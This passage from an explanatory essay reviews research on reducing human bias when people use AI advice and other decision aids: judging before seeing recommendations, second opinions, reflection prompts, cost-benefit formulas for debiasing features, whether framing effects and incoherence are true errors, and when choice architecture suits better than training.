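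People who enjoy demanding thought, a trait psychologists call "need for cognition" and measure with a short questionnaire, seemed to gain most. When the AI was wrong, the share of them who made the best swap rose from 2 to 11 percent. The rise among the others, from 3 to 6 percent, could be due to chance, but both groups got better at finding the ingredient to remove.

People high in need for cognition gained most from the design, but they trusted the program less when it held its advice back and were less willing to use it often (3.44 on a five-point scale, against 3.75). The others rated the versions about the same. Across all participants, the only significant difference in these ratings was that the delaying designs seemed more complex. In Arkes's terms, the design reduces the benefit of taking the shortcut, but each person still decides how much effort to put in.

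### Tests since 2021

Researchers have tested judging first on professional decisions as well as pictures of meals. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, randomly assigned 240 student teachers in China to answer before seeing AI advice, to see the advice first, or to work without AI. They read short classroom scenarios, such as one about a pupil who rarely speaks up but takes notes and finishes the work. For each, they chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons for it. Half of the AI recommendations were right, according to a panel of experts. Each of the others contained one central error, such as inferring from the pupil's silence that the pupil was not engaged, but was written in equally professional language.

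| Outcome | Judged first | Saw advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Right plan and reason when the advice was misleading | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied the misleading advice completely | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Right plan and reason when the advice was right | 65.2% | 66.2% |

When the advice was misleading, students who saw it first did worse than those who had no AI, while students who judged first did about as well as those who had no AI. The difference in the last row could be due to chance, but the experiment was too small to rule out that judging first makes people resist good advice. About two weeks later, most of the students took a test without AI, and Yan analyzed 192 of the results. Students who had judged first got 47 percent right and those who had seen the advice first got 41 percent, a difference too small to show that judging first preserves people's own skill.

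Holding advice back does not always reduce bias. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative AI conversations, cites an experiment in which 373 people assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, most clearly among people low in need for cognition (the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking).

Explaining the advice is a milder alternative, but it doesn't reliably help either. *AI Watchdog* also cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. Arkes's account of strategy errors would predict this, since people check the advice when doing so takes little effort.

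Many AI systems now produce whole drafts instead of single answers, so users can't easily write their own version first. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people do writing tasks with a system that showed its plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, and another answered questions about how the result would change if one step were different. A third group did both, and a control group did neither.

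The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most and did not add to the mental load, but users thought the "what if" questions were more helpful. Asking both kinds brought no further benefit and may have done harm. A company that chose between these designs by surveying its users would probably have picked the less effective one.

### Second opinions

A program that gives a second opinion can also comment on the user's own answer. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 70 American physicians, who diagnosed up to six cases based on real patients. One group of 43 physicians first worked out each case with ordinary resources such as reference websites, then pasted the case and their answer into a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 model. The program had instructions to form its own diagnosis, point out agreements and disagreements, and criticize both sets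 of answers.

The physicians' average score rose from 75 to 82 percent. Scores for the final diagnosis and next steps, the part that matters most to the patient, rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. Fourteen physicians sent the program nothing beyond the case and their answers, and all fourteen still used its second opinion to change something.

The program's second opinion was not fully independent of the physician's. The instructions told the program to analyze the case before considering the physician's answer, but that answer was already in the text it was given. In a sample of 29 such cases, the program's list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48 percent of the time. When a program was not given a physician's answer, its list matched a physician's that closely only 3 percent of the time. Judging first kept the physicians from anchoring on the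 program's answer, but it led the program to anchor on theirs. Software could prevent this by having the model analyze the case in a separate session and passing on the physician's answer only afterwards.

A program can go further and argue against the user's first choice. This idea has good support from Koriat's finding that people judge their confidence better after writing down a reason for the option they rejected. But if a physician is right in four cases out of five, a program that always argues against the first choice will argue against a correct answer four times out of five, and a fluent language model may do so persuasively. The program in Everett's trial partly avoided this problem because it could also agree. The trial tested its criticism and second opinion together, so it doesn't show how much the criticism added. Ghosh's experiment used a gentler approach, with questions that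 challenged the program's plan rather than the user's choice.

### Assistants that prompt reflection

Some recent assistants try to improve how the user thinks without giving a verdict. *CommSense* (Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a plugin of the same name that shows readers of online comments opposing viewpoints. It maps all the comments by topic and tone, and pairs comments that make similar points with opposite feelings. A reminder appears when the comments a reader has marked as useful are 20 percentage points more positive or negative than the full set. The reader collects quotations and thoughts on a board before reaching a judgment.

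Ouyang and colleagues had 24 students evaluate a hotel from 574 real comments, 12 with CommSense and 12 with an ordinary comment page. The CommSense group read a more representative selection, with 1.44 positive comments for each negative one. The ratio was 1.47 in the full set and 1.13 in the other group's reading. Participants rated one another's written judgments without names, and gave an average of 5.77 out of 7 to those written with CommSense and 4.81 to the others.

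The readers wrote fuller and better-supported judgments, but these results don't establish whether the judgments were more accurate, because the hotel had no correct rating to compare them with. A representative selection is also not always the best one. One participant cared mainly about dogs barking at night, and for such a guest a few complaints about noise should outweigh many cheerful comments about pets.

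CommSense seems to have made the task feel easier. On seven-point scales, its users reported less mental demand (3.17 versus 4.58) and less time pressure (2.58 versus 3.50), although they spent about two minutes longer on average. The paper reports no significant difference in effort, but it prints the same averages for effort as for time pressure, apparently by mistake.

Reflecti-Mate, a chatbot for big personal decisions such as changing jobs or having a child, only asks questions. The user first writes down their thoughts without help. The program sorts these into feelings and values, outside circumstances, and past experience. It then asks about a category the user has neglected or for more detail on an undeveloped thought. Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2026), in *Reflecti-Mate*, compared it with a chatbot that used the same language model and had the same goals but did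 not keep track of the categories. Each chatbot had 64 users, all facing such a decision.

Seventy-two percent of Reflecti-Mate's users agreed that its questions had helped them integrate "head, heart, and gut", compared with 44 percent of the other group. The two groups were about equally likely to say that the questions had helped them elaborate on their thoughts. Reflecti-Mate's users wrote more about feelings and perceptions and used less analytical language, as measured by counting certain kinds of words.

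It is hard to say whether any of this helped participants decide. Tarvirdians and colleagues did not ask them to make a decision, did not follow them up and did not report ratings of effort. A mixture of emotional and analytical words also can't be used to check whether a judgment is correct, as a patient's true diagnosis can. People may well value a conversation that makes them feel they have considered everything, but so far there is much weaker evidence that these assistants improve decisions than there is for judging first.

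### Time, effort and annoyance

In Everett's trial, physicians who judged first took an average of 688 seconds per case, 57 seconds longer than those who consulted the program from the start. That difference could be due to chance. When the team left out six physicians who had not followed the instructions, the gap grew to 92 seconds. For a physician with 20 such cases a day, judging first would add 19 to 31 minutes a day.

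Asking users to judge a case before they see the AI's advice demands a lot of people who already feel rushed. The physicians surveyed in Riyadh named lack of time as the main obstacle to using even the short Ottawa rule. Bach and colleagues titled their 2023 study of ophthalmologists' views on reducing anchoring in AI support "If I had all the time in the world". The 30-second wait in Buçinca's experiment is less flexible, since a specialist who recognizes a case in five seconds must still wait another 25.

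Whether people find these tools annoying seems to depend on what they wanted from them. Nearly all of the physicians in Everett's trial enjoyed working with the program, whether or not they had judged first, though they were paid volunteers who probably liked AI already. In the Reflecti-Mate experiment, ten people across the two groups complained that the chatbot only asked questions or said they had expected advice. Patients rate physicians lower when the physicians use AI. Judging first may help with this, because a physician who has already reached a diagnosis can present the program as a check.

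Extra mental effort can also strengthen other biases. Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, had 1,648 people work through classic decision problems in a chat with a program. Some first answered simple yes-or-no questions, such as whether they liked pop music. Others compared several artists, each described in terms of an earlier one, and had to remember the details. The harder conversation was more mentally demanding and, in some of the choices, strengthened the effects of framing and of a preference for the status quo. The added load was unrelated to the choice, unlike a request for the user's own judgment. But a form that asks a tired clinician for a diagnosis, a confidence rating and three reasons may use up attention that the case needs.

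### When the AI is the better judge

The most serious drawback is that users reject correct advice, and this drawback grows as AI systems improve. Suppose a user's estimates are typically off by 15 points and the program's errors are unrelated to the user's. The table shows the typical error (standard deviation) after the user combines the two estimates.

| Program's typical error | User moves 30% toward the advice | User moves halfway | Best possible weight on the advice | Error with the best weight |
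|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 11.4 | 10.6 | 50% | 10.6 |
| 10 points | 10.9 | 9.0 | 69% | 8.3 |
| 5 points | 10.6 | 7.9 | 90% | 4.7 |

When the user and the program are equally accurate, moving halfway from an independent first estimate to the program's cuts the error from 15 points to 10.6. When the program is three times as accurate, the best use of the user's estimate only cuts the program's error from 5 points to 4.7. A user who moves halfway ends up with an error of 7.9, worse than someone who copies the program. Moving halfway can therefore look like anchoring when the program is poor, but it gives an excellent program too little weight. People who judge first may also give their own estimate too much weight because they have a number to defend.

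Everett's trial provides some evidence for this objection. The 27 physicians who could use the program from the start scored 85 percent, against 82 percent for those who judged first, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the physicians who started with the program scored 8.9 percent better, a statistically significant difference. The program alone averaged 87 percent, so neither group clearly improved on it. The objection is stronger now because today's models are considerably more accurate than GPT-4.

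The experiments in favor of judging first used advisers that were wrong on a quarter of the meals and half of the classroom scenarios. How much the design helps depends on that share. If judging first adds G percentage points of accuracy when the advice is wrong and costs L points when it is right, it improves overall accuracy only when the share of wrong advice is above

L / (L + G)

In Buçinca's experiment, the designs raised accuracy at finding the right ingredient by 19 points when the AI was wrong (G) and lowered it by about 5 points when the AI was right (L), so they improve overall accuracy when the AI is wrong more than about 21 percent of the time. In Yan's, G was 16.2 and L was 1.0, which puts the threshold at 6 percent. But Yan's estimate of L is uncertain, and if the true loss were at the upper end of the margin of error, about 12 points, the threshold would be 43 percent. For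 an adviser that is wrong in one case out of 50, judging first would lower accuracy by about 4.5 points on Buçinca's figures and 0.7 points on Yan's.

This calculation treats all errors as equally bad. Catching a rare error, such as a missed cancer, may matter more than many small improvements. The calculation also assumes that a better program's mistakes are as easy to catch as those in the experiments, but they may be harder.

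Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the strictest designs only in the small fraction of cases where they are likely to help. Suppose a program makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 cases and can flag 50 doubtful cases, which include 15 of those mistakes. With Buçinca's figures, making users judge first in every case would produce about 45 fewer correct answers. Doing so only in the 50 flagged cases would produce about one more correct answer and take a twentieth of the time. The scheme depends on the program's ability to flag cases where it is likely to be wrong. Users would also soon learn that they are asked for their own judgment only in doubtful cases, and they might then check the other 950 even less carefully.

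## When correcting a bias is worth the cost

The threshold for judging first compares right answers with wrong ones. An organization thinking of adding a debiasing feature also needs to know how much an error costs, how much of people's time the feature takes, and what it costs to build and run. If it can put a price on each of these, the gain in a year is

net gain = N × (a × c − t − b × d) − F

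N is the number of decisions in which people use the tool, a is the number of errors it avoids per decision, and c is the cost of one such error. The users' time costs t per decision. The tool also causes b new errors per decision, which cost d each. Building and maintaining it costs F a year.

Suppose a debiasing tool covers 10,000 decisions a year and cuts the error rate from 20 to 16 percent. It avoids 400 errors, which saves 80,000 euros at 200 euros per error. Using it takes 3 euros' worth of time per decision, or 30,000 euros, and building and upkeep cost 40,000 euros, so the net gain is 10,000 euros. If people use the tool for only 60 percent of decisions, it avoids 240 errors, which saves 48,000 euros, and takes 18,000 euros' worth of time. Building and upkeep still cost 40,000 euros, so the tool loses 10,000 euros. It breaks even when people use it for 80 percent of decisions.

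| Version of the example | Result for the year |
|---|---|
| As described | gains 10,000 euros |
| People use it in 60 percent of cases | loses 10,000 euros |
| It also causes a new 200-euro error in one use out of 100 | loses 10,000 euros |
| It cuts errors only to 18 percent | loses 30,000 euros |
| People use it only for the fifth of decisions where errors cost most | gains 18,000 euros |

The last row assumes that an error costs 800 euros in a fifth of the decisions and 50 euros in the rest, which still averages 200. When an error costs 50 euros, the tool saves 2 euros' worth of errors and takes 3 euros' worth of time, so people do better without it. But to skip the tool in those decisions, staff have to be able to tell them from the ones where an error costs 800.

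The 60 percent figure is probably optimistic about the effect of non-use, because it assumes that people who skip the tool make no more errors than those who use it. If overconfident people skip it most, the tool misses many of the errors it was built to prevent.

Building costs are sunk once the organization has paid them. Suppose 25,000 of the 40,000 euros a year pays off the original development, so dropping the tool would save only 15,000. Even at 60 percent use, the errors the tool prevents are worth 30,000 euros a year more than the time it takes, so the organization should keep it. Scrapping it because it "loses 10,000 a year" would be another sunk-cost error.

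Each extra feature needs its own calculation, comparing the tool with and without it. For example, if a second frame takes one euro of reading time per decision and costs 5,000 euros a year, it pays for itself only if it prevents more than 75 errors in 10,000 decisions.

### Judgments that are merely inconsistent

It is possible to find out how much harm an error does when it involves debts or fractures, but this is much harder when the only evidence of error is that a person's answers do not agree with one another. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016), in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, distinguish coherence, or whether a person's judgments are consistent with one another, from correspondence, or whether they fit the world. Someone who gives a 99 percent chance that HIV does not cause AIDS and a 1 percent chance that it does is coherent, but a similar belief within the South African government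 delayed treatment and led to an estimated 330,000 deaths. Someone who gives a 99.9 percent chance that HIV causes AIDS and a 1 percent chance that it does not is incoherent, because the two add up to more than 100 percent, but would approve the right drugs.

Arkes and colleagues found 107 articles on the "money pump" but no demonstration of it happening to anyone. Researchers often assume that incoherence costs people money, and the money pump is their usual argument. A person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap, and can repeat the cycle until the money runs out.

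They also looked for evidence of what people lose through preference reversals, in which people choose one thing but put a higher price on another. Suppose someone with 2 dollars would rather have lottery ticket A than B, but values A at 3 dollars and B at 5. A trader lends them 3 dollars and sells them B for 5, swaps it for A, which they prefer, and buys A back for 3. After repaying the loan, the person has no ticket and no money. Of 1,036 articles, only four tested whether people who reverse their preferences lose anything. In three of these experiments, reversals became rare after a few rounds of trading. In the fourth, they stayed as common, but the average loss per reversal fell by 39 percent.

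The search found hundreds of demonstrations of framing effects but almost nothing on the harm they do. The exception was a group of negotiation exercises in which the number of deals sometimes counted toward students' grades. In October 2011, one of the three people running the search also asked about 1,000 researchers on a mailing list for cases in which incoherence had made people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. They proposed ten studies, but only one seemed worth a closer look.

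People with consistent beliefs may not be better informed. In a study of 125 academics, nearly all of them economists, the consistency of their beliefs about prostate cancer screening did not correlate with their accuracy, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs.

Inconsistent choices can be sensible. The economist Amartya Sen imagined a dinner guest who leaves the last apple in the basket out of politeness, but would take an apple if there were two. This breaks the rule that adding an option should not reverse a preference between the others. A program that checked the guest's answers for consistency would flag an error and perhaps ask more questions, although the guest has a good reason.

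Arkes and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of evidence of costs does not show that there are none. Researchers may have thought the costs too obvious to measure. In the experiments on learning, people learned to avoid reversals because a trader kept taking their money. Those results offer little reassurance to a patient choosing between surgery and radiation, who makes the choice once and never finds out how the other treatment would have turned out.

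### What a frame tells the listener

McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, argue that responding to a frame is often reasonable. Their first reason is that a speaker's choice of frame carries information beyond its literal meaning. In one experiment, participants poured water from a full cup into an empty one until both were half full. When the experimenter asked them to put "a half-empty cup" at the edge of the table, they tended to pick the one that had been full. A listener who hears "half empty" can therefore reasonably guess that the cup used to be fuller. Similarly, a doctor who says that 15 percent of patients die may be hinting that the rate is higher than usual.

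An experiment about basketball shows how this can produce a framing effect. People thought a player more valuable when they read that he "made 40% of shots" than when they read that he "missed 60%". After reading the first description, they also guessed that typical players made fewer shots. The researchers then gave these guesses to other people as background, and those people showed the same effect even though they saw both of the player's percentages. People who knew a lot about basketball, and so presumably knew what a normal percentage was, were much less influenced by the wording. But they were as easily influenced as anyone else by the framing of a medical treatment.

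If readers use a leaflet's wording to guess whether a survival rate is good, telling them the usual rate may help more than restating the same figure as a death rate.

But the argument works less well for decision aids than for conversation. A doctor may pick a frame because of what they think of the treatment, while a template uses the same frame for every treatment. A reader who takes the template's wording as a hint will be misled, and a company selling the treatment can choose its wording to give the hint it wants. McKenzie and colleagues also concede that nobody has established this explanation for choices between a safe and a risky option when both have the same frame, which is roughly the form of the lung-cancer problem.

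Their other reason is that people may not have a complete set of preferences. Suppose the tenant from the choice software example has no exact price in mind for a square metre, but thinks it is worth somewhere between 8 and 12 euros of monthly rent. Ten extra square metres are then a good deal at 70 euros more a month and a bad one at 130. At 100 euros, the tenant's preferences don't determine which flat to choose, so the tenant loses nothing if the wording sways the decision.

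The number of errors avoided, and so the formula's result, depends heavily on whether people have settled preferences. In one of McKenzie and colleagues' experiments, participants chose between two programs against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One would save 200 for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone. When the programs were described in terms of lives saved, 71 percent chose the safe one, but only 55 percent did when they were described in terms of deaths. If each person has one right answer, at least 16 in 100 got one of the two versions wrong, an average error rate of at least 8 percent. If those 16 had no settled preference, there could be no errors at all, and a feature that made their answers consistent would not have avoided any.

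In one experiment by McKenzie and colleagues, slightly more than half of the participants thought it was in a patient's interest to be influenced by whether the doctor gave a cure rate or a failure rate. Reading arguments for and against this made no significant difference. Kahneman and Tversky, by contrast, thought that people who notice they have answered inconsistently wish they hadn't. The participants' answers could depend on how the arguments were worded, and McKenzie and colleagues mention another study with rather different results. Still, a designer should not assume that users will welcome a feature that removes framing effects.

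### Biases with a measurable price

Inconsistency sometimes costs money. Kahneman and Tversky had people make two choices at once, one between a sure gain of 240 dollars and a 25 percent chance of winning 1,000, and the other between a sure loss of 750 dollars and a 75 percent chance of losing 1,000. Most people took the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25 percent chance of winning 240 dollars and a 75 percent chance of losing 760. The two options they rejected together give a 25 percent chance of winning 250 dollars and a 75 percent chance of losing 750, which is 10 dollars better whatever happens. McKenzie and colleagues accept that this is an error but doubt that such neatly matched choices often occur outside the laboratory. When they do, a program could correct the error by showing the combined result.

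Shoppers' inconsistencies seem to cost them little. Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, calculated how much a trader could extract from households whose food purchases were inconsistent. Suppose bread costs 2 euros and milk 1 euro in some weeks, and the prices are reversed in others. A shopper buys three loaves and one carton when bread is expensive, and one loaf and three cartons when milk is expensive. The shopper pays 7 euros each time, although the other basket would have cost 5. A trader who bought each basket for 5 euros and sold it to the shopper for 7 could make 2 euros on each. The households' purchases contained many such inconsistencies, but most involved small sums.

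Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, found a link involving much larger sums. In a large experiment, they measured how well a fixed set of preferences could explain each person's choices. A person whose consistency score was one standard deviation higher had 15 to 19 percent more household wealth. This result, published after the 2011 survey of researchers, is the best evidence against the view that incoherence is harmless. But it is only a correlation. People who reason carefully may be both more consistent and better at managing money, in which case a program that made their answers consistent would not make them richer.

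The losses from bias are clearest when someone chooses an option that is worse than another, whatever else they choose. *Links Between Puzzles in Household Finance* (2024), a study of employees at a large public university, begins with the findings that many people choose a health plan that costs more than another without being better, and that many don't make retirement contributions their employer would match. Suppose one health plan charges 2,400 dollars in premiums and makes the employee pay the first 500 dollars of medical bills, while another charges 1,200 and makes the employee pay the first 1,500. If both cover everything beyond that, a healthy employee saves 1,200 dollars with the second plan, and a very sick one still saves 200.

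Liu and Sydnor (2022), in *Dominated Options in Health-Insurance Plans*, estimated that at about half of firms, the plan with the higher deductible (the amount employees pay before the insurance starts) was the better deal across a wide range of medical needs. Choosing it typically saved more than 500 dollars a year. A tool that moved 5 in 100 of the employees who used it to the cheaper plan would save them an average of about 25 dollars each, enough to cover quite a few minutes of their time.

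The employer might calculate a lower figure than 500 dollars. Liu and Sydnor think the price gap may arise because employers pass on the difference in average cost between the two plans. If the cheap plan is cheap partly because healthier people choose it, the gap will shrink as others join. Part of the 500 dollars is then a transfer between colleagues, so the error costs the employee more than it costs everyone combined.

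Framing can also do serious harm in court, as Arkes and colleagues point out. In one experiment, 27 judges and other legal professionals and 127 advanced law students read files on rape cases in which DNA was the main evidence. Some read the accuracy of the test as conditional probabilities, and others as counts of people, such as how many in 100,000 would match without being the source.

| Outcome | Conditional probabilities | Counts of people |
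|---|---|---|
| Professionals who correctly estimated the chance that the defendant was the source | 13% | 68% |
| Students who did | 1% | 44% |
| Professionals who voted guilty | 45% | 32% |
| Students who voted guilty | 55% | 33% |

Two defendants with the same evidence against them could get different verdicts because their expert witnesses expressed it differently. The remedy is for every court to use the clearer format, which doesn't make testimony longer.

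### What the reviews of debiasing tools found

*Debiasing Judgements Using a Distributed Cognition Approach* (Dharanikota, Howie and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 80 articles that tested 100 ways of reducing bias by changing something outside the decision maker's head. Fifty-nine changed how information looked, for instance by adding a graph, 34 changed the task, for instance by splitting it into steps, and seven changed the makeup of a group. The articles reported that 80 of the 100 worked, 6 worked partly, and 14 did not work, including two that made the bias worse.

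Dharanikota and colleagues counted a method as effective if it produced any statistically significant reduction in bias, so the 80 percent success rate does not show how large the reductions were. They did not combine the effect sizes because the studies were too different. They also warn that researchers may not have published their failures. All but two of the studies took place in laboratories or other controlled settings, and 28 used only students.

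The formula depends on the size of the effect, which small studies tend to exaggerate. Suppose a researcher tests the invented tool, which cuts errors from 20 to 16 percent, on two groups of 100 people. The result will be statistically significant only if the groups happen to differ by about 11 percentage points or more, which is over two and a half times the true effect. If only significant results are published, readers will think the tool is far better than it is. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the true difference, the researcher would need about 1,450 people in each group. The studies in the review had between 27 and 4,101 participants in total.

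A useful feature may have an effect too small for almost any experiment to detect. The second frame in the earlier example is worth adding if it prevents 75 errors in 10,000 decisions. Detecting that drop in the error rate, from 16 to 15.25 percent, would take about 37,000 people per group. A large bank or health service could run such a trial with its ordinary customers, but a clinic could not, and would have to rely on tests of understanding or on other people's results.

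Dharanikota and colleagues call for studies that measure how much time and mental effort a debiasing method takes. They suggest asking, before using one, how much harm the bias could do, how often people perform the task and whether they have time to spare. These questions correspond closely to c, N and t in the formula. They also discuss "rebiasing", in which a designer uses one bias to offset another. For instance, a program could show the evidence against a person's view first, so that anchoring counteracts confirmation bias. The designer has to know the strength of both biases, and Dharanikota and colleagues recommend thorough testing before anyone relies on rebiasing for important decisions.

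### Teaching people or rearranging the options

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias to Improve Organizational Decisions* (Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti, 2024) compares two ways of reducing bias in organizations. It uses "debiasing" narrowly, for training, warnings and feedback that help people think differently. The other, choice architecture, changes how options are arranged so that people choose better without having to think differently. For example, an employer could teach employees how deductibles work (debiasing) or make the cheaper health plan the default (choice architecture).

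Fasolo and colleagues found 100 experiments, of which 32 tested debiasing in this sense, 62 tested choice architecture and 6 combined them. None compared the two directly. The debiasing studies were also much smaller, averaging 232 participants compared with 2,254 in the choice architecture studies, and only 5 of the 32 took place in the field. Fasolo and colleagues therefore offer their advice on when to use each as proposals for researchers to test.

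| Circumstance | Training, warnings or feedback suit | Choice architecture suits |
|---|---|---|
| Time and attention | People who have some to spare | People who have little |
| Trust in the designer | Low trust, since the purpose is open | High trust |
| Goals | People who disagree about what is best | People who share a goal |
| Staff turnover | Low | High |
| Type of decision | New, complex or uncertain | Routine and stable |

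Turnover is a reason to prefer a tool, because employees who leave take their training with them, while a redesigned form works for a newcomer on the first day. The number of decisions each person makes matters too. Suppose a training session takes 15 euros' worth of time and reduces errors as much as the invented tool, which takes 3 euros' worth of time per decision. Leaving aside what each costs to build, training is cheaper for anyone who makes more than five decisions before they leave or forget what they learned. In one of the training experiments, the benefit lasted up to three months, so a person who makes one such decision a year would be better off with the tool.

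Trust matters because people seldom see why a designer has arranged options in a certain way. Fasolo and colleagues report that people dislike such designs more when the designer has opposing political views or competing interests. Acceptance is also a problem for training, which helped people less if they thought they were less biased than others.

Combining the two approaches takes up both the designer's time and the user's. In a field study of 9,532 people choosing health plans, adding training to a better arrangement of the plans had no additional benefit. Other combinations have worked, but six studies are too few to predict which ones will.

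### Who should set the standard

Designers can steer people toward the best option only after someone decides what "best" means. Fasolo and colleagues excluded studies where that depended on personal preferences, so their advice does not settle what to do about decisions such as whether to take tamoxifen.

Correcting a bias is easy to justify when one health plan costs employees more than another whatever happens. Hardly anyone would knowingly choose the more expensive plan, so an employer could make the other plan the default or stop offering the bad one. Either change would take less of employees' time than any calculator. The employer should still check for reasons to prefer the more expensive plan that the figures leave out, such as an employee being unable to pay a large bill in January.

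Facts can settle whether an ankle was broken, but not how many missed fractures are acceptable in return for fewer X-rays. If the hospital alone sets the standard, it may give too little weight to the harm it doesn't bear. Patients and physicians should have a say, and the hospital should publish the number it chooses so that people can object.

Retirement saving is a harder case. Fasolo and colleagues note that designers have set defaults on the assumption that people should save more, whatever the individuals preferred. That is probably right for most people who never got round to filling in the form, but wrong for someone paying off an expensive debt. A card lender should not choose the standard alone, also because it earns interest when customers repay slowly. A public regulator is better placed to set a minimum standard for card repayments, though it too knows little about any one customer's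 circumstances.

When the right choice depends on personal values, the person who lives with the result should decide what counts as a good choice. A tool can ask for the user's goal before it recommends anything, explain why it ranked one option first, and make it easy to choose another. Fasolo and colleagues suggest similar measures, including defaults that people can adjust. Asking about goals takes the user's time, and the wording of the question may influence the answer.
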